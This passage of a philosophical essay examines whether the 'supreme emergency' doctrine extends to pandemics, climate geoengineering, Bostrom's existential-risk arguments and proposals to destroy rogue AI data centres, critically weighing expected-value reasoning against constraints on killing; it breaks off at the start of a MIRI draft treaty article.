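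## Emergencies with no enemy: pandemics and climate change

Walzer wrote his doctrine for wars, and nuclear deterrence also assumes an adversary. An epidemic, a flood or an asteroid could destroy a community just as completely without anyone intending it. In 2008 the Swedish philosopher Per Sandin asked whether the plea of supreme emergency covers such dangers. Statman had pointed out that the standard cases share three features: the danger threatens a particular community, someone malicious causes it, and the forbidden acts harm members of the group that poses it, not bystanders. It is unclear how much of the doctrine still applies when there is no malice.

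As Benbaji reads Walzer, the case for bombing Germany rested on the murderous regime the Nazis would have set up after winning, and would have been the same if they had obeyed every rule of war. This favours extending the doctrine to pandemics and climate change, since it makes the outcome matter more than the enemy's conduct. But Walzer feared an outcome that people would inflict on others, whereas a plague can kill as many people without bringing a murderous regime to power.

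### The farmers and the flu

In Sandin's example, people in a poor part of the world live on small family farms, close to their pigs and ducks. Flu viruses mutate readily in these conditions and cause epidemics every year. There is now compelling evidence that an unusually contagious and deadly strain is emerging among the farmers. If nobody acts, large numbers of people will die around the world, and one community, "ours", will be almost wiped out. The farmers know nothing of this, and there is no time to explain. The only way to stop the pandemic is to do something normally forbidden, such as isolating them by force or force-feeding them drugs or vaccines with gruesome and sometimes lethal side effects.

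Governments have done comparable things to fight yellow fever and plague. Sandin cites forced removals and draconian punishments for breaking sanitary rules. He admits that the evidence on quarantine during flu pandemics is thin, and that quarantine probably achieves little once a virus has spread through the general population. Containing an outbreak at its source seems possible, at least in theory.

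The remedy breaks a general constraint against seriously harming innocent people to protect others, rather than noncombatant immunity, which strictly applies only in war. Isolation alone hardly needs a doctrine of emergency, since states already quarantine healthy travellers who may be carrying a disease. Forced treatment that kills some of the farmers is much harder to justify. But the medical officers do not want anyone to die, and their plan works just as well if every farmer survives the drugs, whereas the officers who chose German morale as a target needed people to suffer. To match that case, Sandin would need a version in which the only remedy was to kill the farmers before any of them could leave.

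### Whether Walzer's doctrine can be stretched

Sandin thinks a version of Walzer's doctrine can cover the farmers. Walzer says a supreme emergency endangers a community's deepest values and its survival, and Sandin takes him to mean that any threat to the community's survival also threatens its values. Floods and infections can wipe out communities, so they can endanger those values too, and people may find that prospect as overwhelming as conquest.

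Sandin borrows part of this interpretation from Toner (2005), an opponent of the doctrine. In *Just war and the supreme emergency exemption*, Toner objects that if a threatened community may kill innocent people, then threatened individuals may do so too. He considers this a significant problem for the doctrine, though not a decisive refutation. He also suggests that Walzer's threshold is probably damage that would tend to destroy the institution of morality itself. On this reading, a commitment to moral rules in general justifies temporarily suspending one of them.

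An epidemic might do damage of that kind. The philosopher Tom Sorell has argued that emergencies of any origin can pull people into a "moral black hole", and that this justifies extraordinary measures to prevent them. But historians dispute the common idea that societies become more violent after plagues. Primoratz replied to Walzer that people went on thinking about right and wrong even in the Nazi camps. It seems even more plausible that they would do so in a town during a flu epidemic.

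The reading also doesn't quite fit Walzer. He says a constraint stays in force even when a leader breaks it, which is why the leader is guilty. If the officers had suspended the rule rather than broken it, they would have no reason to feel guilty, and the farmers would have no complaint. Toner's own objection is harder to avoid when there is no enemy. Only a government can bomb a foreign city, but a frightened neighbour with a rifle could stop an infected farmer from leaving, for much the same reason as the state.

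Sandin concludes that the doctrine is probably indefensible when extended to emergencies with no enemy, because communities disappear and ways of life change without morality coming to an end. Walzer's talk of being overwhelmed also describes how people react, not what they may do. Walzer seems to assume that people who cannot help thinking like utilitarians have no duty to think otherwise, but many people can help it. These are good objections, but they apply equally to Walzer's original doctrine, as Sandin largely accepts, so the absence of an enemy does not make the doctrine any weaker.

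### Orend's rules for desperate people

Orend's version, in which desperation excuses acts that nothing can justify, applies to natural threats without modification. Sandin still rejects it, partly because Orend claims that animal instincts will drive a country in mortal danger to do anything to prevail. Sandin objects that only people have instincts, and that these may lead them to flee and abandon their country. If instinct did compel the choice, there would also be no dilemma, because letting the community die would not be an option.

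Sandin's other objection is that most of the five rules Orend offers people in this position are moral rules, although Orend presents them as rules of prudence. The rules are to act only as a last resort, announce what they intend to do, appeal for international help, aim only at survival, and have a reasonable chance of success. Sandin tests them on the case of the farmers. If the officers announce their plan, the farmers may hide or run, spreading the virus further. If the drugs have only a tiny chance of working but nothing else has any, a purely prudent community will use them. The reason not to use them is that it would be wrong to expose the farmers to great danger for so small a chance of success.

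Sandin then argues that, as moral rules, all of them except right intention amount to weighing costs against benefits, as any consequentialist would. But the farmers are owed an announcement even when secrecy would work slightly better, because it gives them a chance to object, propose something else or agree. Sandin is right, though, that Orend cannot explain this while denying that morality still applies.

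### Intention, knowledge and profit

Sandin calls the farmers innocent threats, a term from the American philosopher Robert Nozick, whose example is a person thrown down a well at somebody standing at the bottom. The falling person will kill but has done nothing wrong. The farmers are more like the falling person than like Statman's German street cleaner, who posed no danger to anyone. Many people think force against an innocent threat is permissible. But if, as Statman holds, the right to kill an attacker depends on the attacker's responsibility for the danger, the farmers are no more liable to be killed than the street cleaner.

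A person can be liable to defensive harm, meaning that he loses his usual protection against it, even if he acts without malice. Milgrim (2026), in *Geoengineering as Defensive War*, a University of Washington dissertation, uses a case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan in which someone recklessly or negligently creates a danger without wanting to hurt anybody. The people in danger may still defend themselves against him because he is responsible for a threat he could have foreseen and avoided.

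What the farmers know therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a health officer explains the danger and offers them other livestock, and they refuse. They are now reckless, and forcing them to comply is much easier to justify. A family that refuses because it expects to starve is less to blame than a poultry company that conceals test results to protect its earnings. Acting for profit removes the excuse of hardship and makes it fair for the company to bear the cost of removing the danger, but it does not by itself make anyone liable to be killed. Intention still matters, partly because it affects whether force is necessary. Someone who wants to kill will not stop when warned, whereas people who endanger others for money, as critics accuse AI developers of doing, may respond to regulation, lawsuits or a better offer.

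Liability also comes in degrees. *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War* points out that if innocently contributing to a threat were enough to make someone liable, very few people would be exempt, since nearly everyone pays taxes, votes or works in a relevant industry. A person's responsibility must therefore be proportionate to the harm inflicted on him. But under such a strict standard, many of the soldiers a defending army needs to kill are not liable either. The difficulty is greater with climate change, since people contribute to it through everyday activities such as commuting.

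### Climate change as an unjust war

Kyle Fruh, a philosopher at Duke Kunshan University, and Marcus Hedahl, of the US Naval Academy, argued in a 2019 article that high-emission countries are waging war on low-lying ones. In a 2023 Prindle Institute interview, *Climate Change is Unjust War with Kyle Fruh and Marcus Hedahl*, they counted their children and grandchildren among the victims.

Milgrim reconstructs Fruh and Hedahl's argument in detail. States such as Tuvalu, Kiribati and the Maldives may lose the territory they need to exist. One of them might respond with solar geoengineering, a deliberate cooling of the planet, which would alter other countries' weather without their consent. That would violate those countries' sovereignty, so it would need the kind of justification that war needs. The threatened state has such a justification, because a just cause requires that someone be responsible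 for a serious, unjustified threat to a political community, but not that they intend harm. A country whose neighbour negligently lets its nuclear plants leak has a grievance of this kind. Fruh and Hedahl conclude that if the threatened state may defend itself in this way, the emissions it is defending itself against must be an unjust war.

They deny that this is preventive war. If a state is slowly poisoning a river, the country downstream need not wait until the water is lethal. The sea at Funafuti, in Tuvalu, rose by an average of 3.92 millimetres a year between 1977 and 2022, or about 18 centimetres in all, though the measurement has a wide margin of error. The damage has begun, but it may take decades to destroy the country, which leaves time for other remedies. The requirement of imminence can therefore be met when force may not yet be necessary, which seldom happens in ordinary wars.

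The danger also differs from massacre, since Tuvalu's people could survive abroad. On Shue's strict reading of Walzer, losing their state would not be enough for a supreme emergency. Primoratz counts the expulsion of a people from its land as a moral disaster, so he would have more reason to accept their claim, although nobody is trying to expel them.

The last step in Fruh and Hedahl's argument is the weakest. Milgrim grants that a country about to be swamped by a volcanic eruption might take extraordinary measures, even though it has no enemy. If so, a threatened state might be right to cool the planet whether or not anyone had attacked it. The permission therefore does not prove that there was an aggressor, and Milgrim has to show independently that there is one. He argues that the high-emitting states jointly maintain a danger they have long understood, just as members of a coalition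 share responsibility for a war that none of them could have fought alone. But allies in a war usually coordinate and pursue a common goal, while most emitters would prefer the others to stop. The philosopher Dale Jamieson objects that the victims do not divide neatly by country either, because poor people suffer most everywhere. Milgrim replies, correctly, that the same is true of wars. India, which he calls a grey-area state, is a harder case for him because it is the third-largest emitter in total but has low emissions per person and severe losses from drought and flooding.

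### Who suffers from the remedy

Milgrim examines stratospheric sulfate injection, which would spread reflective particles high in the atmosphere, as a large volcanic eruption does. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the Earth by about half a degree Celsius over the following year. Injection would be comparatively cheap and could work within years, whereas removing carbon dioxide would take decades. In *Solar Geoengineering*, Floyd (2023) thinks a single actor or small coalition is increasingly likely to use such technology.

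Researchers can test the regional effects of stratospheric aerosol injection only by computer modelling or by doing it. Some researchers have linked the Pinatubo eruption to drought in the Sahel and floods along the Mississippi, though both might have happened anyway. If an island state caused a drought in the Sahel, the people who went hungry would include some of those least responsible for climate change. The guilt of the emitting states would not justify harming them. In this respect, the island's position resembles Churchill's in Norwegian waters more than that of a state defending itself, because the harm would fall on neutrals.

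The political philosopher Patrick Taylor Smith illustrates the problem with a man whose apartment is visited by an assassin. If the man shoots at the assassin and the bullet goes through the wall and kills a neighbour, the death is an accident. If he swaps the numbers on the two doors so that the assassin kills the neighbour instead, he has redirected the danger onto someone else. Smith thinks geoengineering is more like swapping the numbers. The comparison is slightly unfair, since cooling the planet might also help many of the neighbours. Milgrim accepts that geoengineering would redirect harm, but denies that this is enough to rule it out. He would allow it only when a community's basic existence is at stake, when nothing milder will work in time, and when the state cools the planet as little as possible, consults and compensates those affected, and continues to cut emissions. These conditions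 are sensible, but a state that could meet them all would be close to having an international agreement, and its reason for acting alone is that there isn't one.

Rich countries have a much weaker case for using the same technology. The climate ethicist Stephen Gardiner argues that they cannot plead self-defence for their continued emissions, because they have other options and helped to create the danger. Smith, in *Who May Geoengineer*, adds that they cannot easily justify geoengineering as protection for the poor either. They would be removing a threat they had caused by a method that is convenient for them but risky for the people they had endangered. Smith's objection is about who may impose the risk, so it would hold even if the spraying had the same effects whoever did it.

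Countries harmed by the spraying could also plead self-defence. *Geoengineering Wars* (Martin and Moore, 2025), a law article, examines the possible use of force to stop a state from geoengineering on its own. Just war theory normally denies that both sides can be defending themselves justly, but an island threatened by rising seas and a farming country threatened by drought from the spraying might each have a strong claim against the other, even though neither had done anything wrong beforehand. *Geoengineering, Agent-Regret, and the Lesser of Two Evils Argument* (Svoboda, 2015) discusses the view that a climate emergency could be a genuine moral dilemma, in which geoengineering would be impermissible even if it were the best option. Like Orend's account of supreme emergency as a moral tragedy, this view does not help a government that has to decide.

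### Private resistance

Climate activists also appeal to emergency, and often to human extinction. McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, asks how the risk of extinction affects which forms of protest are permissible. He does not assume that extinction is likely. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that some people could survive even 13 degrees of warming, but McLaughlin doubts that this rules out extinction, because climate change could also kill through war, disease and the collapse of societies.

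The Swedish writer Andreas Malm defends sabotaging fossil fuel infrastructure on these grounds. He weighs property rights against a value that "must tend towards the infinite because it encompasses all values". His examples are much milder than this language, such as letting activists deflate the tyres of large cars if they warn the owners. McLaughlin observes that radical environmentalists overwhelmingly reject violence against people, and that serious injustice could justify some unlawful protest even without a threat of extinction. He also reports the worry that invoking extinction seems to justify anything. Malm's argument gives grounds for that worry because, although he stops at property, an infinite value would also outweigh human lives.

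## Human extinction as the stake: Bostrom's case for pre-emptive action

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, argued that preventing human extinction could justify attacking a country that had attacked nobody. He was more explicit than Malm, who never said how much force an infinite value would justify. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to permanently and drastically limit its potential. The clearest case is extinction risk, the chance that all human beings die.

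### Force as a last resort

Bostrom's example is a laboratory that has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects atom by atom. Anyone with an assembler could make tiny self-replicating robots that would destroy the biosphere, and designing these is much easier than building a defence against them. Plans for the robots may already be on the internet, and other laboratories will soon have assemblers. Bostrom thinks a hostile government, a hate group or a lone psychopath would sooner or later release the robots. The only protection would be to restrict the use of assemblers everywhere until a defence was ready.

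Bostrom hopes that most countries would accept the restrictions. The others would come under pressure to join, and if every attempt at persuasion failed, a powerful state or coalition would have to compel them by force or the threat of it. He holds that the need to save humankind then overrides the usual rule against violating another state's sovereignty, and that acting is "a responsibility that must not be abrogated". He applies this only where inaction would lead to an existential catastrophe with high probability. The attackers should use only enough force to reduce the danger to an acceptable level. Perhaps they should also compensate the people of the country they attack, many of whom would bear little or no blame for their leaders' decisions.

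Walzer could accept much of this, since the danger is grave and force is a last resort, but not Bostrom's treatment of imminence. Bostrom would let states act before anyone had released a destructive robot, because humanity cannot learn from a disaster that kills everyone. Russell gave a similar reason for threatening the Soviet Union, and he too wanted to use a temporary lead to force other countries into a system of control. Bostrom assumes less about motives, since his argument needs only one person who would use the weapon, whereas Russell had to predict that two governments would go to war. But Bostrom stipulates what the technology can do, and nobody has built a general assembler since he wrote in 2002. A real government would have to guess whether the machine was possible, how soon others would have it and whether a defence could come first.

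Bostrom also tries to avoid the objection to preventive war by arguing that a government commits an act of aggression when it decides to develop the technology without adequate regulation, because this endangers the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. The comparison is reasonable for the government, whose recklessness can make it liable to defensive force. It does not extend to the country's citizens, as he concedes by suggesting compensation. His argument that the emergency overrides sovereignty does not establish permission to attack civilians deliberately. Yet most laboratory staff are civilians, and a nuclear-armed government might retaliate. The requirement that attackers use minimum force does not limit how many people die in a war that follows.

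### Policing a vulnerable world

Seventeen years later, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom turned from single attacks to permanent institutions. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if people could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

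Bostrom hypothesises that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In this condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, mentions a real example, the Gaia Liberation Front, which has urged a lone person or small group to exterminate humanity with engineered germs.

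Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a drop in global GDP of more than 50 percent lasting over a decade. He sets the threshold below extinction because he thinks a disaster of that size could outweigh reasonable objections to drastic measures.

Bostrom considers milder remedies and finds them insufficient. Halving the number of people who want to destroy civilisation might reduce the danger from easily made weapons by only 5 or 10 percent, since one remaining person might be enough to do it. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. States would therefore need to intercept anyone who began preparing an attack. In his illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software flags suspicious behaviour to human "freedom officers",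 who can send the police or a drone. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 percent of world GDP in total. Domestic surveillance would not stop governments from attacking each other, so a general solution would also need global governance strong enough to make them cooperate.

Bostrom qualifies these proposals heavily. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be at all confident that it is false. He says almost nothing about the dangers of universal surveillance or world government, and warns readers not to infer that he considers them minor. In a passage reproduced on GreaterWrong, he calls his argument a pro tanto reason to strengthen surveillance and policing, meaning one that other reasons may outweigh. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies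 make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

Watching innocent people is a much smaller wrong than killing them, but universal surveillance would affect everybody. Bostrom acknowledges that the world stays permanently vulnerable if no defence against a weapon is possible. The permission to watch everyone would then have no end date, like Walzer's permission for nuclear deterrence. A world authority would also have to deal with states that refused to join it, a problem Bostrom's 2002 proposal would solve by force.

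### The arithmetic of extinction

These proposals do not depend on exact figures, but Bostrom's reasons for putting extinction ahead of other problems do. The expected value of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a policy lowers the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 9.9 percent. With eight billion people alive, it saves 0.001 × 8 billion, or 8 million, expected lives. The policy will almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives, but it has a one in a thousand chance of saving everyone.

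The total is much larger if it includes the people who will never exist should humanity die out. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion more people could live on Earth if humanity survived another ten million years. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom used a figure of 10¹⁶, or ten thousand trillion. A population of one billion people, each living 100 years, would reach that total in a billion years. On that figure, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸, or 100 million, lives. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, credit the 10¹⁶ figure to an earlier paper by J. G. Matheny. They also quote far larger totals, which Bostrom reaches by supposing that our descendants settle space and run conscious minds on computers.

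The table compares these populations. Its last column shows how much an attack that kills a billion people would have to reduce extinction risk to save as many expected lives as it takes, if the constraint against killing is given no weight.

| People counted | Number | Expected lives saved by a 0.1-point cut | Expected lives saved by a cut of a millionth of a point | Cut that offsets a billion deaths |
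|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive today | 8 billion | 8 million | 80 | 12.5 points |
| Sagan's future population | 500 trillion | 500 billion | 5 million | 0.0002 points |
| Bostrom's future population | 10¹⁶ | 10 trillion | 100 million | 0.00001 points |

The larger totals treat a person who never exists as a loss comparable to a death. They also assume that surviving the present danger leads to a very long future. In 2002 Bostrom thought it misguided to put the overall probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent. If the risk were 25 percent in every century, humanity could expect to last only about three centuries after this one, and the future would contain tens of billions of people instead of 10¹⁶. Anyone who thinks the danger is both great and lasting cannot use the largest figures. Bostrom can answer that the risk will fall once humanity has defences against its own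 inventions, but the calculation then depends on the risk staying low for ten million centuries.

Another difficulty comes from multiplying huge values by tiny probabilities. Bostrom described it in a 2009 dialogue, in which a mugger persuades Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The promise is almost certainly false, but the reward is so large that expected value favours paying. Cremer and Kemp know of no practical and consistent answer to this problem. People who worry about extinction usually reply that its probability is not tiny. But the case for using force depends on how much a particular attack would change that probability. Even if extinction were 10 percent likely, a given attack might reduce the risk by only a minute amount, or increase it.

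### Walzer's last limit

Walzer's last limit is that leaders must not cause an even worse disaster, and the only loss he names as greater than the end of a community is "the destruction of humanity itself". In a war between states, this limit forbids a government to save its own people by an act that would kill everyone. But when the threat is extinction, the limit rules out nothing, because there is no worse disaster to cause.

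When the stake is human extinction, proportionality still rules out remedies that would add at least as much risk of extinction as they removed, but it permits nearly everything else. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than five billion people could starve after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Even a war on that scale would be a lesser disaster than extinction if some of humanity would survive and recover. Necessity still requires leaders to choose the least harmful method that works, but it does not limit how much harm that method may do. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, makes a related objection to Bostrom's scale of risks, which does not count mass suffering as existential if humanity can survive it.

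This problem would remain even if extinction were nearly certain and nobody counted future people. Expected-value reasoning adds another problem because it makes an emergency easier to claim. Walzer treats gravity and imminence as separate conditions, so the size of a harm cannot make up for its being unlikely or distant. Bostrom's 2002 requirement of high probability has a similar effect. But expected-value arithmetic does not justify that requirement, since a tiny change in probability is just as valuable if the future at stake is large enough.

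If lives saved are multiplied by the probability of saving them, giving the constraint against killing a large but finite weight does little to limit pre-emptive attacks. Suppose a threshold deontologist thinks that killing one innocent person is as bad as letting a thousand die. An attack that kills a million people is then permissible if it saves a billion. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the attack needs to reduce the risk of extinction by only 0.00001 percentage points. Walzer can avoid this result by refusing to multiply lives by probabilities, and an absolutist can avoid it by refusing to let any benefit outweigh the killing.

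### What critics fear the argument permits

In a 2016 book, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who found Bostrom's reasoning hard to fault in the abstract, described where it could lead in practice. In his example, the CIA tells the US president that someone in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who he is or where in Germany to find him. A president who took Bostrom's figures literally might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons, because a one-in-a-million chance of losing 10¹⁶ lives amounts to ten billion expected deaths, more than a hundred times the population of Germany. If we count only people alive today, the figure is 8,000, so the case for the attack depends entirely on counting people who do not yet exist.

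Peter Singer once shared much of Bostrom's outlook. In an essay with Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage, which Torres quotes, he wrote that the worst thing about extinction would be that "there would be no future generations". By 2021 he was more worried about how people might use this idea. In his column "The Hinge of History", he warned that comparing present problems with extinction can make them seem almost negligible and can justify almost anything that improves humanity's chance of surviving long enough to spread beyond Earth. He pointed out that Marx never expected a regime to terrorise people in his name. Singer preferred ways of reducing extinction risk that also help people now living. His warning is telling because, as a utilitarian, he does not object in principle to calculating with lives. Torres has given the same warning in harsher terms.

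Cremer and Kemp use the term "response risk" for the danger that a remedy itself does harm. Bostrom's early advice on AI may be an example. In 2002 he recommended the early development of superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, because it could help with other dangers. Toby Ord, who shares much of Bostrom's outlook, now ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the coming century.

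Much of Cremer and Kemp's evidence comes from the history of emergency powers. The United States adopted the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and its provisions broadly underpin the surveillance that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013. Fear of nuclear war led the country to let one person order an attack that could kill tens of millions of people, and to make its government much more secretive. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency provisions, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. The study does not establish that the provisions caused the additional deaths, because governments may use more of them when a response is already going badly.

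Cremer and Kemp oppose Bostrom's surveillance proposals, arguing that the armies, technology companies and powerful states that would control the cameras are also the main creators of dangerous technology. They find little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. They also think he gives up too quickly on banning technologies, citing a 1976 convention against the hostile use of weather modification, which seems to have curtailed research.

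Bostrom's definition of existential disaster also includes a permanent halt to technological progress, which complicates any ban on a technology. Someone who expected a ban to cause such a halt could use his argument to justify force against the people imposing it, so supporters and opponents of the technology could both claim the same emergency.

Cremer and Kemp are not entirely fair to Bostrom when they call surveillance his preferred solution, since he leaves the final judgment open. But they are right to worry about how others will use his work. They quote a popular 2021 version of the argument, in which influential readers were urged to consider that fundamental changes in policing or governance "might be the only way" to stabilise civilisation. People can repeat a sentence like that without the qualifications in the original paper, as they did with Churchill's phrase "supreme emergency".

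Their own remedy is democratic control, because they think it vanishingly unlikely that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion living people to improve the odds of a distant utopia very slightly. This is plausible when the citizens would be among the dead, but less so when the victims are foreign. In a 2017 survey experiment, the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino found that about 60 percent of Americans would approve of a nuclear attack that killed two million Iranian civilians if it avoided an invasion expected to kill 20,000 American soldiers.

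### The longtermists' replies

The Oxford philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are the most important feature of many choices today. The main example in their 2019 paper is someone deciding how to spend money to do good. When they move from what would be best to what people ought to do, they limit the argument to choices that involve no serious moral constraint, so it does not justify killing. But the argument also relies on the idea that our duty to produce good outcomes grows with the stakes, and they do not show that a constraint would hold if the stakes were high enough.

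MacAskill went further in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He wrote that simple calculations that seem to justify harming people are almost never correct in practice, and that doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it would bring about the best outcome. The first claim is very persuasive for small changes in risk, because nobody can estimate an attack's effect on the probability of extinction to within a millionth of a point. The attack might start an arms race, drive research into secrecy or destroy the trust needed for a lasting agreement, and any of these could easily outweigh the supposed benefit.

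In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord advises against taking irreversible action alone. When several groups decide independently whether to act, the group that most overestimates the benefits is likely to act first. If ten groups each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that an attack was justified, the chance that at least one would attack would be about 65 percent. Ord also warns readers never to abandon their integrity, even when the stakes are high and others are moving slowly, because a single person who did so could discredit the whole cause.

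These are good reasons for restraint, but they are mostly about consequences. Ord's warning against acting alone counts heavily against a private attacker or a single state, but less against the broad coalition Bostrom would prefer. Bostrom gives a different kind of reason in his 2002 paper, where he proposes the rule "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He calls this a rule of thumb, not an absolute principle, because morality has other aims too. The case for overriding constraints depends on how much those aims weigh against humanity's survival, which he does not say.

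### How bad would extinction be?

Greaves, MacAskill and Ord think the loss of future generations would be an enormous harm. Torres and others deny this, which removes the largest numbers from the calculation. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and sorts philosophers by what they think of each.

On what Torres calls equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. On further-loss views, the absence of humanity afterwards is also bad. Derek Parfit, who held a further-loss view, thought the difference between a war that killed 99 percent of humanity and one that killed everyone was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99 percent war. Pro-extinctionists think the absence of humanity would be an improvement, although almost none support killing people to bring it about.

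Torres accepts, with some qualifications, an equivalence view, on which a catastrophe gets worse as more people die and stops getting worse once everyone is dead. Violent extinction would still be the worst possible catastrophe, and knowing that no one would come after them might add to the last people's suffering. But a remedy that killed seven billion people would be nearly as bad as the extinction of eight billion, so Walzer's last limit, which excludes very little on Parfit's view, would again exclude a great deal.

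The Brazilian philosopher Murilo Vilaça replied the following year in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (2026). He complains that Torres claims philosophers lack a robust framework for the question without properly reviewing their work. He reports that a search for "artificial superintelligence" and "theoretical framework" found 259 results. Torres did owe readers more evidence for so broad a claim, though a count of search results is weak evidence of their quality. Vilaça also objects to Torres grouping very different movements together, and to the label "digital eugenics" for a paper he had co-written. That paper asked what might carry on human values if extinction were unavoidable, and he denies that it supported replacing humanity.

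Vilaça also suspects that Torres has fallen for a "charismatic" extinction threat, one that attracts attention because it is exciting to imagine. He wants people to divide their limited worry according to the evidence. This criticism is harsh on Torres, who doubts that AI will cause extinction and discusses the scenario only to ask how bad it would be. It applies better to anyone considering force, because Walzer requires that a leader not be too easily overwhelmed, and vivid dangers overwhelm people more readily than dull ones. Vilaça offers no rival account of how bad extinction would be, so his criticisms leave Torres's main distinction intact.

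Other philosophers give reasons for ignoring the interests of people who may never exist. As Torres reports, Jan Narveson sees nothing bad in everyone freely choosing not to have children, even if humanity died out as a result, and concludes that we have no duty to keep the species going. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns reaches a similar conclusion from contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People who never exist cannot object to a principle that prevents their existence, but the people an attack would kill can object to dying. If this is right, the interests of possible people, however many there are, cannot outweigh the constraint against killing actual people.

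In 2022 the philosopher Emma Curran raised a related problem for longtermism that applies even if future people do have claims on us. Cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point gives each of them only one chance in 100 million of benefiting, while each victim of an attack would lose his life. If morality compares people's claims one at a time instead of adding them up, the victims have the stronger claim. But this view can also make it hard to justify ordinary safety measures that spread small benefits over millions of people.

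Even if possible people are left out, some case for force remains, because eight billion living people have a claim not to be killed. An attack that reduced the risk of extinction by 20 percentage points would save 1.6 billion expected lives, and a threshold deontologist might well permit some killing for that. But the reduction has to be large. If killing one person is as bad as letting a thousand die, an attack that killed a million people would have to reduce the risk by at least 12.5 percentage points. An attacker who claims a reduction that large has to produce evidence that other people can check.

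## Proposals to destroy a rogue AI data centre

In March 2023 the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in TIME magazine that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre if its owners were developing powerful AI in defiance of a worldwide ban. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, believes that a superintelligence built by anything like present methods would kill everyone. Bostrom had imagined an attack on a laboratory with an assembler, a machine that nobody has built, but companies already owned data centres when Yudkowsky wrote and were rapidly enlarging them.

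### Yudkowsky's airstrike

Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite moratorium on large training runs, the long computations that produce the most powerful AI models, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. An open letter had just called for a six-month pause in such training, which he thought far too short. Under his proposal, states would shut down the largest computer clusters, track every specialised chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training. He wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, participating states should fear a shooting war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to say openly that preventing extinction by AI ranks above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies will run some risk of such an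 exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

Some critics replied that bombing a country that never signed a treaty does not enforce the treaty. Others summarised the proposal as a demand to bomb, or even nuke, data centres. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, rejects these summaries. He says he meant that states would use force to protect an otherwise working ban, and never that a man with a truck bomb would attack one data centre while all the others kept running. He adds that a conventional missile would be enough, and he counts the taboo on the first use of nuclear weapons among the great achievements since the Second World War.

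His example is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he thinks diplomats should tell it plainly that it was terrifying the United States and China, and that they would destroy the data centre with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, because it would know how badly that would end. But he accepts the risk, because he does not think fear of a nuclear first strike should let one country wreck an arrangement that protects all life on Earth. The 2026 post therefore refutes the idea that he wanted the attackers to use nuclear weapons, but he is still willing to risk provoking someone else into using them, which is where most of the danger lies.

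Yudkowsky compares the threat to the force behind ordinary law. In a well-run country, people know which acts will bring the police, so they can avoid violence by not committing them. He wants a ban on superintelligence to work the same way, so he insists on stating the threat plainly. On one historical view he cites, Hitler invaded Poland partly because he mistook Britain's polite diplomatic warnings for a conciliatory attitude. An announced threat gives its target a way out, which a surprise attack does not. But as Yudkowsky concedes, predictable force can still be unjust. A protection racket, for example, also lets shopkeepers avoid violence by paying.

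### Article XII of the MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues turned the proposal into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a MIRI report published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers learned to build it safely, which could take decades. The coalition would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need its approval and monitoring. It would also restrict research into more efficient methods. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

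Article XII covers what the draft calls Protective Actions. Its main terms are these.

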